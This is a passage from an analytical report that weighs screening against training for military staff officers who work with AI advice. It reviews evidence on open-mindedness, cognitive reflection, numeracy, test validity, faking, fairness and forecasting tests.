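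Cau and Spano asked a similar question and added AI advice. Participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. After each of 20 practice cases, they learned whether they were right and whether their confidence had matched the result. In the first study, 116 of 128 people were overconfident by more than five points on average. High and low scorers on AOT did not differ significantly in accuracy or calibration.

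In the second study, 159 people did the same practice and received a chart summarising their calibration. Each person then judged 20 new cases in one of three groups. The first group worked alone. The second saw an AI's advice after giving a first answer. For the third, the researchers used each person's confidence and accuracy in practice to decide whether and when to show the advice. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

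| Group | Accuracy, practice → main task | Calibration error, practice → main task |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.3% → 60.4% | 19 → 19 |
| AI advice after a first answer | 62.9% → 70.3% | 19 → 9 |
| AI advice adapted to the person | 60.7% → 67.1% | 22 → 13 |

Feedback alone produced no measurable improvement in the group without AI, where the number of overconfident people went from 42 to 44 out of 53. The comparison with the practice average could miss a small early gain, because any quick learning in the first few practice cases would have raised that average too.

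The groups with AI improved, but not by learning to spot bad advice. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 cases, and most participants would have done better by accepting all of its advice. After twenty rounds of feedback on their own judgment, overconfident people who saw the advice after giving their own answer ended up agreeing with it on 89% of the cases where it was right and 86% of those where it was wrong, so they had learned very little about when to trust it.

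In Cau and Spano's study, people with high AOT scores were more accurate than low scorers by 4.1 percentage points in practice, before they saw any advice, and by 3.9 points in the main task. The margin of error is too wide to show whether the gap stayed the same, and it could have almost closed or almost doubled. The researchers had chosen the number of participants to detect medium-sized differences between groups, and a change in a four-point gap is much smaller than that.

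The results on reliance make AOT look less useful than it first appears. Among the 95 overconfident people who had AI help, high scorers agreed with the AI more often when it was right and, it seems, also when it was wrong, though the second difference just missed statistical significance. That looks more like readiness to accept advice than skill in judging it. It also conflicts with Swaroop and colleagues' finding that over-reliers had lower AOT scores. Open-minded people may give more weight to any second opinion. If so, selecting for AOT would help a staff with a strong AI system but could harm one with a weak system.

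### Ability and the forecasting course

The Good Judgment Project's forecasting course is a better test because it improved accuracy in all four years. Chang and colleagues expected more able forecasters to gain more from it. They combined scores on matrix puzzles, numeracy and the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) into one measure of ability and tested whether the effect of training depended on it.

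The table compares how much ability helped people with and without the course. The ability figures show the improvement in standardised accuracy for each unit of the combined score. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across forecasters, so a smaller number means their accuracy was more alike.

| Year | Value of ability, no course | Value of ability, with course | Spread, no course | Spread, with course |
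|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability course | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 1, scenario course | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

In the first year, training seems to have narrowed the gap between forecasters. Trained forecasters' accuracy varied less and depended less on their ability. The interaction between training and ability was statistically significant only for the scenario course, which taught people to challenge assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. Chang and colleagues suggest that the most able trained forecasters had reached a limit on how accurate anyone could be.

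In the next three years, the interaction disappeared, and ability helped trained and untrained people about equally. The researchers tested several traits in each of four years, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. They also found no interaction between the course and either AOT or the amount of practice.

These samples were still small for testing whether the gain from training depends on ability. The second-year analysis, with 317 people, had a good chance of detecting an interaction only if each extra standard deviation of ability changed the gain by at least about 0.3 standard deviations, which is half the average gain that year. The results make it unlikely that the course erased the advantage of higher ability, but it could have reduced that advantage by a fifth.

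Years of practice did not clearly narrow the gap either. The link between CRT scores and accuracy was more than three times as strong in the first year as in the fourth, but the link between numeracy and accuracy was slightly stronger in the fourth. Long practice cannot explain the weaker CRT link, because nearly nine in ten forecasters in the fourth-year experiment were newcomers.

Some training may widen the gaps between individuals. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) tested short lessons on how machine learning works. According to He and colleagues, the lessons reduced over-reliance among people who performed well on the task but did not change how poor performers used the AI. If officers responded the same way, giving the lesson to a whole staff would help only those who already performed well.

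### Can people learn to be open-minded, reflective or numerate?

If a course could raise the traits themselves, a military could teach what it would otherwise have to select for. Evidence for this would have to come from a trial in which the course raised a trait, the trait was still higher months later, and people's judgments improved as a result.

Numeracy is the most obvious candidate for training, since schools and universities already teach it. Chang and colleagues cite several studies in which university statistics courses improved students' reasoning about probability. The courses lasted much longer than a typical experiment, but students were not randomly assigned to them, so those who chose statistics might have improved anyway. In one of the studies, students with higher scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test, improved slightly more, though the correlation was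 only 0.16 and just missed statistical significance. Such teaching would raise everyone's numeracy but would be more likely to widen the gaps than to close them.

The Good Judgment Project's one-hour course improved people's forecasts and taught some of the skills that numeracy tests measure, such as starting from how often similar events happen. It did not make less numerate people as accurate as more numerate people. Numeracy scores taken before the course still predicted accuracy in every year, in samples that included trained and untrained forecasters.

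Reflection seems harder to teach by explanation. In Chang and colleagues' review of earlier research, simply telling people about biases was the cheapest method and the least effective. It worked better to teach them a procedure, such as looking for reasons their first answer might be wrong or answering the same question twice and comparing the answers. One of the studies taught the principles of weighing costs against benefits, and both more and less educated people made better decisions afterwards.

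A procedure can make officers question AI advice without making them more reflective. An officer who lists three reasons to doubt every AI assessment because a form requires it is doing what a reflective person does unprompted, and may stop when the form is withdrawn. A headquarters can still benefit by keeping the form, but the officer's compliance is not evidence that they have become more reflective or that the habit would carry over to a task without the form.

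Haran and colleagues cite an eight-month course that suggests teaching can change how people think, but few staff officers could spare eight months. Higher scores on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking (AOT) after such a course would be weak evidence that their thinking had changed, because the course shows people which answers sound open-minded. It would be better evidence if they looked for more information, or changed their forecasts more readily when the facts changed.

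It is also unclear how long these effects last. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier experiments because some trained people for only 10 to 15 minutes and few tested them again. In the calibration course for Canadian intelligence analysts, Kelly and Mandel gave most participants the final test within five days, and half within about a day. The benefit of the forecasting course lasted a whole season, but trainees kept forecasting throughout, and the experiment measured their accuracy, not their reflectiveness or open-mindedness.

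### The case for longer and more realistic training

Supporters of training can reply that these experiments were a weak test of it. The tutorial on logic questions had only four examples, and the income study had 20. Martin and Mandel's participants compared the populations of cities. The analysts' course was longer, but its practice questions were general knowledge, such as whether Mars is farther from Earth than Venus. Since the analysts' gains did not carry over even between the course's two types of question, there is little reason to expect results from comparing city populations to carry over to assessments of an enemy brigade.

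*Stay calibrated* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team's guide to better decisions in organisations, argues that people can build calibration like physical fitness, through habit, feedback and repetition, without needing to be brilliant. Its examples are weather forecasters, bridge players and superforecasters. Kelly and Mandel add racetrack bettors and point out that weather forecasters, bettors and experienced bridge players all get prompt feedback on their judgments. Intelligence analysts rarely do. On this view, analysts and staff officers are badly calibrated because of how their work is organised, and a short course can't replace years of seeing how their judgments turn out.

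This is a good argument for giving staff regular feedback, but the examples are weaker evidence that everyone can reach the same standard. People who bet badly tend to lose their money and stop, and poor bridge players may give up before they become experienced. The Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters for their accuracy, so their performance is at least as much evidence for selection as for training.

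Training may improve everyone without narrowing the gaps between them. The forecasting course, with real geopolitical questions and months of practice, was the training closest to staff work. After its first year, it gave able and less able people about the same benefit.

A fairer test would use officers and realistic staff problems. Researchers would measure the officers' traits, then give several months of feedback to a randomly chosen half. Each officer would then judge a hundred pieces of AI advice instead of six, so the scores would depend much less on luck. A single staff college class might still be too small to show whether the weaker officers gained more, so the researchers would probably have to combine several years of classes.

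## How much could screening add compared with training?

Screening could add more than a short course if the test had a validity of 0.3 and the military could reject about half its candidates. But if the military already selects officers on general ability, a test of cognitive reflection or open-mindedness would probably add no more than about 0.1 standard deviations, which is less than a modest course that improved everyone by 0.2. These estimates rest on evidence from forecasting and other jobs, because no study has yet measured the validity of any of these tests for AI-advised staff work.

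### The selection-gain formula

Personnel psychologists estimate the benefit of a test with a formula that dates from the 1940s:

average gain in performance = validity × average test score of those selected

Test scores and gains in job performance are both measured in standard deviations, so the average candidate scores 0 on the test. With a validity of 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above average on the test perform 0.3 standard deviations above average on the job, on average. The top half of candidates average 0.80 on the test, so choosing them instead of picking at random gains 0.24. Choosing the top fifth, who average 1.40, gains 0.42. *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to software for these calculations, gives an example with a validity of 0.35, in which choosing the top fifth gains 0.49.

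The benefit of a course does not depend on the number of candidates. The table shows the gain from screening at three levels of validity, and how selective a military would have to be for screening to beat a course assumed to improve everyone by 0.2 standard deviations. This assumption is cautious, since the Good Judgment Project's forecasting course achieved 0.3 to 0.6.

| Validity | Gain from taking the top half | Top fifth | Top tenth | Screening beats the course if the military takes fewer than |
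|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 6 in 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 38 in 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 58 in 100 |

At a validity of 0.1, roughly what AOT achieved in the Good Judgment Project, screening beats training only if the military accepts at most 6 of every 100 candidates. The military must also be more selective if the course is more effective. At a validity of 0.3, screening beats a course with an effect of 0.3 standard deviations only if the military accepts fewer than 38 of every 100 candidates, and a course with an effect of 0.6 only if it accepts fewer than 6.

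The formula assumes a large pool of candidates. A headquarters that fills one post from five eligible officers cannot count on one of them being exceptional. With a validity of 0.3, its expected gain is 0.35 rather than the 0.42 the formula gives.

The number of right answers in a standard deviation also varies. If officers' scores have a standard deviation of 5 right answers per 100, screening with a validity of 0.3 and taking the top fifth adds about two right answers per 100, and the course adds one. Both would add fewer if the AI system were so good that most officers did about equally well.

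### When the gains add up

A military can screen officers and then train the ones it selects. The two gains can be added if the course helps high and low scorers equally. The forecasting course gave more and less able people about the same benefit in three of its four years, so adding the gains is a reasonable first estimate. Selecting the top fifth on a screen with a validity of 0.3 and then training them would gain 0.42 + 0.20 = 0.62.

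The total is smaller if the course mainly helps people who score low on the test. Suppose the course's benefit falls by 0.1 for each standard deviation increase in test score. Officers in the top fifth would then gain only 0.06 from the course, and the total would be 0.48.

How long each gain lasts also matters. If a course produces a gain of 0.2 that disappears after the first year of a two-year posting, its average gain over the posting is 0.1. Screening with a validity of 0.3 would then add more than the course if the military took fewer than about 81 in 100 candidates, as long as the test predicted performance equally well in both years.

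Screening also only changes which officers fill which posts, whereas a course can improve the whole force. If the selected fifth perform 0.42 standard deviations above average, the other four-fifths perform about 0.1 below. That does little harm if the others go to jobs where handling AI advice does not matter. But if they go to other AI-advised posts, those posts lose as much performance in total as the screened posts gain.

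### How much officers still differ after screening

Screening, like training, leaves most of the differences in performance between people in place. If a test has a validity of 0.3 and the top half of scorers are selected, the variance in performance among them is still about 94% of the variance among all candidates. A randomly chosen selected officer would perform better than a randomly chosen rejected one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if the test did not predict performance at all.

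The Taylor-Russell tables, published in 1939, express a test's benefit as the share of selected people who turn out to be satisfactory. That share depends on the test's validity, the selection ratio (the share of candidates selected) and the base rate (the share of all candidates who would be satisfactory). *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives an example in which half of the candidates would succeed and the employer takes the top fifth. With a validity of 0.35, about 70% of those selected succeed.

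The next table applies the same calculation to lower validities. The employer again takes the top fifth.

| Validity | Satisfactory, if 50% of candidates would be | Satisfactory, if 90% of candidates would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 96% |

If 90% of officers already handle AI advice well enough, even the best of these tests raises that share by only six percentage points. However, this cuts the share of unsatisfactory officers from 10% to 4%, which could justify screening for a post where one bad officer does great harm.

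Requiring a good score on each of several tests quickly shrinks the pool of candidates. AOT and CRT scores correlated at 0.30 in one of Haran and colleagues' studies. At that correlation, requiring a top-half score on both tests would keep only about 30 of every 100 candidates. The tables don't define satisfactory performance, so a military would have to decide how many mistakes with AI advice it can tolerate.

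### Cognitive reflection and job performance

The CRT has the most evidence from ordinary jobs. *Criterion Validity of Cognitive Reflection for Predicting Job Performance and Training Proficiency* (Otero, Salgado and Moscoso, 2021) combined seven samples totalling 1,508 people. The average correlation between cognitive reflection and job performance was 0.28, or 0.31 after a correction for errors in measuring performance. With a correlation of 0.31, selecting the top fifth of candidates by test score alone would raise average job performance by 0.43 standard deviations compared with random selection.

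However, correlations for the original three-item test ranged from 0.01 to 0.34 across the samples. The performance measures included laboratory tasks, a work sample, assessment centre ratings (scores from a set of job exercises) and teachers' proficiency. The 0.01 came from 245 people rated on their overall job performance, which is closer than a laboratory task to how most employers judge their staff. The literature search ended in December 2019, so the results don't cover people working with today's AI systems.

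Overlap with intelligence is a bigger problem for a military that already tests ability. Otero and colleagues put the correlation between cognitive reflection and intelligence at 0.53. With two tests, the combined validity R is given by

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the validities of the two tests and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. Otero and colleagues used 0.44 for intelligence and 0.36 for cognitive reflection, which is their figure after a further correction for errors in the reflection test itself. The combined validity is 0.465, so cognitive reflection adds only 0.025 to intelligence.

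The selection-gain formula can also estimate the gain from adding a reflection test, using the test's added validity instead of its full validity. If the top fifth of candidates are selected, the gain is 0.025 × 1.40, or about 0.035 standard deviations. To match a training course worth 0.2 standard deviations, the selected officers would have to average eight standard deviations above the mean, which no real group of candidates could do.

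The CRT would add more if the validity of intelligence were lower. At 0.31, the same formula would give a combined validity of about 0.39, and adding the CRT would gain 0.11 for the top fifth. But Otero and colleagues cite two studies that gave both kinds of test to the same people, where the reflection test explained only an additional 1% and 3% of the variance in performance. Those results fit the smaller estimate better. *Cognitive reflection and general mental ability as predictors of job performance* (Salgado, Otero and Moscoso, 2019) likewise found that reflection predicted performance about as well as intelligence did, but improved only slightly on the prediction from intelligence alone.

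Cognitive reflection added even less to predictions of grades and exam results, raising their validity from 0.620 to 0.622. A staff college that already has ability scores would therefore learn almost nothing from the CRT about who will do well in its courses.

AOT would probably add little too. If an AOT scale had a validity of 0.2 and were uncorrelated with an ability test whose validity is 0.31, the two together would have a validity of 0.37, and adding AOT would gain about 0.08 standard deviations for the top fifth. If the AOT scale's validity were 0.1, the gain would be about 0.02.

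These small gains assume that the military uses ability scores to fill the posts. Many officers may instead get staff jobs because of their rank, record or availability. In that case the CRT could add much more, but so could any ability scores the military already has on file, without any extra testing.

### Lower estimates for established tests

Psychologists have recently lowered their estimates of how well even established tests predict job performance. For years the standard validity estimate for tests of general ability was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction, and lowered the average validity estimates for many tests by 0.10 to 0.20.

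The mistake arose because earlier reviews often applied the same large correction to all studies. When an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the scores of those hired are only 60% as spread out as the scores of all applicants, and the usual correction multiplies the observed validity by about 1.67. But roughly 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and employers had usually chosen them by other methods. Sackett and colleagues show that the right correction for those studies is generally below 10%.

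*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new validity estimates. The table also shows the gain from selecting the top fifth of candidates, using the new estimates.

| Method | Old validity | New validity | Gain from taking the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
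| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, have an average validity of 0.42, but most validities range from 0.18 to 0.66 across studies. The most valid methods tend to be designed around a particular job, which suggests that a test of handling AI advice might predict more than a test of general thinking style. Adding a test to several good ones gains little, though. Sackett and colleagues found that dropping the ability test from a set of six methods reduced the combined validity only from 0.61 to 0.56.

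The validity estimate for ability may still be too high. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total, and put the validity at 0.22. At that level, screening adds more than a course with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations only if an employer takes fewer than about 43 in 100 candidates.

### Ratings, hands-on tests and military performance

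In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) reply that the low figures come from relying on supervisors' ratings, which can miss how well people do the work. In Project A, a large US Army research programme, ability correlated at only 0.15 with a measure based on supervisors' and peers' ratings. Its correlation with general soldiering proficiency, which also drew on knowledge tests and hands-on tests, was 0.65 after correction for range restriction. The Armed Forces Qualification Test, an entry test for recruits, had a validity of 0.44 across hands-on tests in four branches of the US military.

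This objection matters for AI-advised work because researchers can score many decisions about AI advice as right or wrong, and ability might predict those scores better than it predicts a commander's annual report. But Sackett and colleagues point out that soldiers taking a hands-on test know someone is watching and probably do their best. Whether an officer checks the fortieth routine AI assessment on a night shift depends more on effort and habit, so ability may predict it less well.

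*Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, 1992) directly compared selection with training, using soldiers who operated the Patriot missile system in simulated air battles. Moving up one category on the entry test made at least as much difference to their performance as a year of experience or frequent training. Soldiers with higher scores lost fewer of the assets they were defending, shot down more hostile aircraft and wasted fewer missiles.

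Other studies show large effects of both ability and training. *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel* (Kavanagh, 2005) describes one in which three-person teams had to make a communications system work. Lowering a team's average ability score by one category cut its chance of success from 63% to 47%. In another study, a 10% reduction in career training hours was associated with a rise in unsatisfactory aircraft carrier landings from 14% to 24%.

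These results are good evidence for selecting on general ability, but they provide no evidence about open-mindedness or reflection. They also come mainly from soldiers operating equipment, whose ability scores may vary more than those of staff officers.

### What reduces validity among staff officers

Earlier selection reduces the gain from testing the same thing again. Suppose a military has already picked the top half of applicants on an ability test with a validity of 0.3, and now uses that test to choose the best fifth of them for staff posts. The chosen officers are the top tenth of the original applicants and perform, on average, 0.53 standard deviations above the original mean. Officers picked at random from the top half would already average 0.24 above it. The second screening therefore gains 0.29, compared with 0.42 in an unselected group.

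Selecting people on ability also makes related tests less predictive of performance. With the correlations that Otero and colleagues used, CRT scores among people in the top half on ability would be about 91% as spread out as before selection. But the CRT's correlation with performance would fall from 0.36 to about 0.25, because these people would differ less in the ability that links the two. AOT's correlation with performance should fall less, because AOT is less related to ability.

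Poor measures of performance lower the observed correlation between test scores and performance without making the selected officers any worse. Sackett and colleagues give a reliability of 0.46 for ratings of overall performance in managerial jobs, compared with 0.61 in other jobs. The observed correlation is the true validity multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a true validity of 0.30 would appear as 0.20 in a study of managers. Staff work is probably closer to management than to manual work, so a validation study that relied on commanders' ratings could easily miss a useful test. Scoring officers' responses to many pieces of right and wrong AI advice would give a better measure.

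An unreliable selection test, by contrast, reduces the real gain, because the military chooses some people who scored well by luck. Correcting for this error shows how strongly the underlying trait is related to performance, but the military has to select people using their actual scores. So 0.31 is a better estimate than 0.36 of what a CRT could achieve on its own.

### The missing validity figure

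To estimate the gain from screening staff officers, a military would need the correlation between their test scores and how well they later handle AI advice on the job. Nobody has published that figure for AOT, the CRT or numeracy. The nearest evidence comes from forecasting and from short experiments with AI advice, mostly on puzzles. In forecasting, Himmelstein and colleagues' full set of intake measures explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy.

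The National Research Council's *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015) advised the US Army to fund basic research on resistance to biased thinking in general. It found little evidence that such resistance is a stable trait, and said the problems of measuring it had to be solved before the Army could use it to select recruits. It noted a lack of measures for individuals, with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) as a notable exception.

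Until someone measures the validity directly, reasonable guesses are 0.1 to 0.2 for AOT and 0.2 to 0.3 for the CRT or numeracy when used alone. Narrowing these ranges would require a large study. If a study of 100 officers found a correlation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.38, so the test could be useless or could beat most courses. With 800 officers, the interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.27.

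## Which tests would still work when careers depend on the result?

Most of the evidence on these traits comes from people who had little reason to cheat, but an officer who wants a posting has a reason to. Questionnaires are the easiest screen to fake. Reasoning tests still work if the questions are new and someone supervises the candidates. Work samples are the hardest to fake because candidates have to do the task, but a reliable one takes hours, and a new AI model can make it out of date within a year.

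### Faking a questionnaire

Candidates can fake a good score on a scale of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) without coaching. For example, one item that Stanovich and Toplak give is "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence", and a candidate who never changes their mind can still tick "completely agree".

Even honest answers may not show how a person thinks. According to UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, the short scale measures whether people believe that actively open-minded thinking is good, and people can believe that without thinking this way themselves. Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of existing scales in *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test*. In their alternative, people read about a situation and judge possible responses to it. That may come closer to behaviour,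 but a candidate can still pick the response that sounds most open-minded.

Research on faking has mostly used personality questionnaires. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between the two groups. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* avoids that problem by combining 20 studies that tested the same people twice, once as applicants and once with little at stake. They scored moderately higher as applicants. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) puts the increase at 0.59 for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion.

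None of these figures is for AOT. Openness is the closest trait, and its small increase is mildly reassuring. But the pattern varied between jobs, probably because applicants exaggerate the qualities they think a job needs. Candidates who know that a post involves judging AI advice will guess that open-mindedness counts.

Suppose a quarter of candidates exaggerate enough to raise their AOT scores by one standard deviation, and the rest answer honestly. If the military takes the top fifth, an exaggerator has a 43% chance of selection and an honest candidate 12%, so exaggerators get 54% of the places. The true AOT scores of those selected still average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.40 if everyone had been honest, so the military loses only about a tenth of the gain it expected. Most of the harm falls on the honest candidates, who would each have had a 20% chance of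 selection if nobody had exaggerated.

Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, found that personality tests predicted performance less well when jobs depended on them. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, a 2025 review, concludes that faking lowers validity but that the tests keep some predictive value. It covers several countermeasures, such as warnings and forced-choice questions, in which candidates choose between statements instead of rating each one. Many of these countermeasures have drawbacks.

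Asking directly about AI use doesn't solve the problem of dishonest answers. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents a 13-item questionnaire on how critically people use AI, and its developers retested people after one or two weeks. Such a retest can show whether answers are consistent in the short term, but not whether officers would answer honestly if a posting depended on the result.

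A timed test that records how much evidence candidates look at would be harder to fake, because those who searched only to seem thorough would lose points elsewhere.

### Remembered answers and chatbots

Candidates can't raise their score on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) by exaggerating, but they can by remembering answers. One of its three questions, the bat-and-ball problem, appears in Daniel Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which some staff officers will have read. One remembered answer adds a point, which is roughly a standard deviation.

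In six studies with about 2,500 participants, Michał Białek and Gordon Pennycook found that people who had seen the CRT before scored higher, but their scores still predicted other measures, such as numeracy and susceptibility to biases, about as well as newcomers' scores did. They suggest that less reflective people don't realise, even the second time, that the easy-looking questions are hard. But the participants had little reason to look up the answers, while officers competing for a post would have a strong incentive to do so, and the questions would circulate after the first round of selection.

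Current chatbots solve Cognitive Reflection Test problems, number series and numeracy questions in seconds, so a test taken at home partly measures whether the candidate used one. Candidates would have to sit the test in a supervised room without their devices.

The military would also need a stock of new questions. Changing the bat and ball in the bat-and-ball problem to a rifle and a scope would not be enough, because anyone who knows the trick will recognise it. AI can draft new problems quickly, but testers would still have to try them on a large group to learn how hard each one is and whether its wrong answer tempts people.

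### Differences by sex and education

Supervising the test and using new questions do not remove differences in scores between groups. In Frederick's original paper on the CRT, men averaged 1.47 out of 3 and women 1.03, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Averages also ranged from 0.57 among students at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at MIT. In the OECD's surveys of adult skills, men score higher on numeracy than women on average, and graduates score much higher than people with less education.

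A gap of 0.4 has a large effect when few candidates pass. If equal numbers of men and women applied and the military took the top fifth, about 25% of the men and 14% of the women would pass. If it took the top half, 58% of the men and 42% of the women would pass. A rule of thumb in American employment guidelines from 1978 treats a pass rate below four-fifths of another group's as a warning sign, and the women's rate is below that threshold in both cases. The gap could be smaller among officers, since the military has already selected them.

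The law depends on the country and on who takes the test. American courts have generally held that the main employment discrimination law, Title VII, protects civilian employees of the armed forces but not uniformed personnel. British equality law covers the armed forces, with some exceptions. It allows a test that disadvantages women only if the test is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

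In either system, unequal pass rates are easier to defend with evidence that the test predicts job performance. No military yet has that evidence for the CRT or numeracy tests in posts where staff receive AI advice. The CRT also adds too little to an existing ability test to justify even a modest loss of fairness.

Most staff officers have degrees, so the subject they studied may matter more than how long they studied. An engineer will usually find numeracy questions easier than a historian with equally good judgment. A headquarters that sets a high pass mark could therefore lose some of the people who know most about the enemy.

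### A one-hour forecasting test

The Forecasting Proficiency Test is partly a reasoning test and partly a work sample. Mark Himmelstein, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues developed it as a quicker alternative to months of forecasting in a tournament.

Some of its tasks measure reasoning about probability. One tests for denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer a 9-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance because 9 is larger than 1. In another, people revise a probability as new evidence arrives.

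The rest of the test consists of real forecasts. One example, from *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, is the 12-month change in American food prices in May 2024. For each question, people give five figures, chosen so that they think the result has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the last. In simulations, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* found that this format measures skill with fewer questions than asking for the probability of an event.

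Candidates finish the forecasting test in an hour, but the outcomes of the events they forecast may not be known for weeks. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a way to score forecasts without waiting, by measuring how far each one is from the group's average forecast.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that its test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, up from just over 60% in an earlier version. That is a correlation of about 0.87 between test scores and accuracy, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for single tests in the tournaments. But the 75% refers to accuracy at forecasting, and the test itself includes forecasts. It does not estimate how well the test would predict an officer's handling of AI advice.

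The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as proven superforecasters. However, a third of the superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile, so a staff that accepted only the top quarter would turn them away.

The reasoning tasks are better at identifying weak forecasters than strong ones. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,194 people who took these tasks and made 36 forecasts. Their combined score on the tasks correlated with accuracy at 0.67, which explains about 45% of the variance. Most of the tasks gave more information about people of below-average ability than about people of above-average ability.

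Such a test suits screening out, where the military sets a low pass mark and rejects only clear failures. If test scores correlated with performance at 0.67, rejecting the lowest-scoring fifth of candidates would remove 54% of the worst-performing fifth. At 0.3, a more cautious figure for staff work, it would remove 33%, compared with 20% if the military rejected the same number at random. With the lower correlation, average performance would rise by only about 0.1 standard deviations, but the military would keep four-fifths of its candidates.

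The high correlations between test scores and forecasting accuracy may depend on who took part. The participants in an earlier study by Merkle and colleagues were 170 people recruited on Facebook, probably including some who rushed through everything and did badly on both the tests and the forecasts. Staff officers have already passed several rounds of selection, so there may be few weak candidates left to find. The narrower range of ability in a staff college class would lower the correlations.

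### Shorter tests and coherence

Merkle and colleagues used that earlier study to see how much testing time they could save.

| Tests used | Typical time | Correlation with forecasting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All the tests | 103 minutes | 0.70 |
| CRT, denominator neglect, Berlin Numeracy Test, vocabulary and number series | 17 minutes | 0.61 |
| The same, plus matrix puzzles and a test of abstract reasoning | 38 minutes | 0.67 |

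The CRT is in the short set because it gives a lot of information for the two or three minutes it takes. Matrix puzzles are more informative overall but take about 11 minutes.

In an adaptive test, a candidate's results so far determine what comes next. Merkle and colleagues simulated one with the results of 146 people. Everyone started with the denominator neglect test, which alone gave a correlation above 0.5. After each test, a computer updated the person's score and chose the test likely to add the most information. The correlation stopped improving after about an hour.

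But the computer chose much the same order for everyone, so a fixed order would work almost as well. It would also be easier to explain to an officer who appeals the result. The drawback is that every candidate would see the same few tests first, so those would leak soonest.

Another short test measures coherence, meaning whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, the chance that a brigade crosses a river within 72 hours can't be lower than the chance that it crosses within 48. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a scale of such questions and used it in three forecasting tournaments. Higher scorers made more accurate forecasts, and the scale predicted accuracy better than any other trait or demographic measure they collected.

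Exaggerating doesn't help officers on a coherence test, and examiners can score the test immediately. But it overlaps with ability tests, correlating at 0.47 with both matrix puzzles and number series in the data from Merkle and colleagues. Officers could also learn the rules in an afternoon, and the test would then partly measure who had taken the class. If learning the rules improved their forecasts, the military should teach them to everyone.

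### Is working well with AI a separate ability?

All these tests measure people working alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who solved problems with and without AI. The problems were in maths, physics and moral reasoning, according to Envisioning's *Human-AI Synergy* (2026). A statistical model estimated each person's ability to work alone and their ability to work with AI, and found that the two were distinct. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI but not alone.

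This is a good reason to test officers with an AI system, but weaker evidence about calibrated reliance. A person who can talk freely with a chatbot may do well by asking better questions, without being better at spotting its mistakes. Riedl and Weidmann also found that high-ability people still performed best overall with AI, although lower-ability people gained more from it. A headquarters that wants the most accurate final answers would therefore still want able officers.

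*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot in which general cognitive ability seemed to stop predicting accuracy when people had AI. Teams of three discussed questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each person then made their own forecast. Among the 35 people without AI, general cognitive ability correlated with accuracy at about 0.45. Among the 42 with AI, that correlation was 0.10, while a measure of perspective-taking correlated with accuracy at 0.32.

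With groups this small, the difference between 0.45 and 0.10 could easily be due to chance. Team members also influenced each other, which makes the result even less certain. Perspective-taking scores came from a questionnaire, so candidates could fake them, as they could fake AOT scores.

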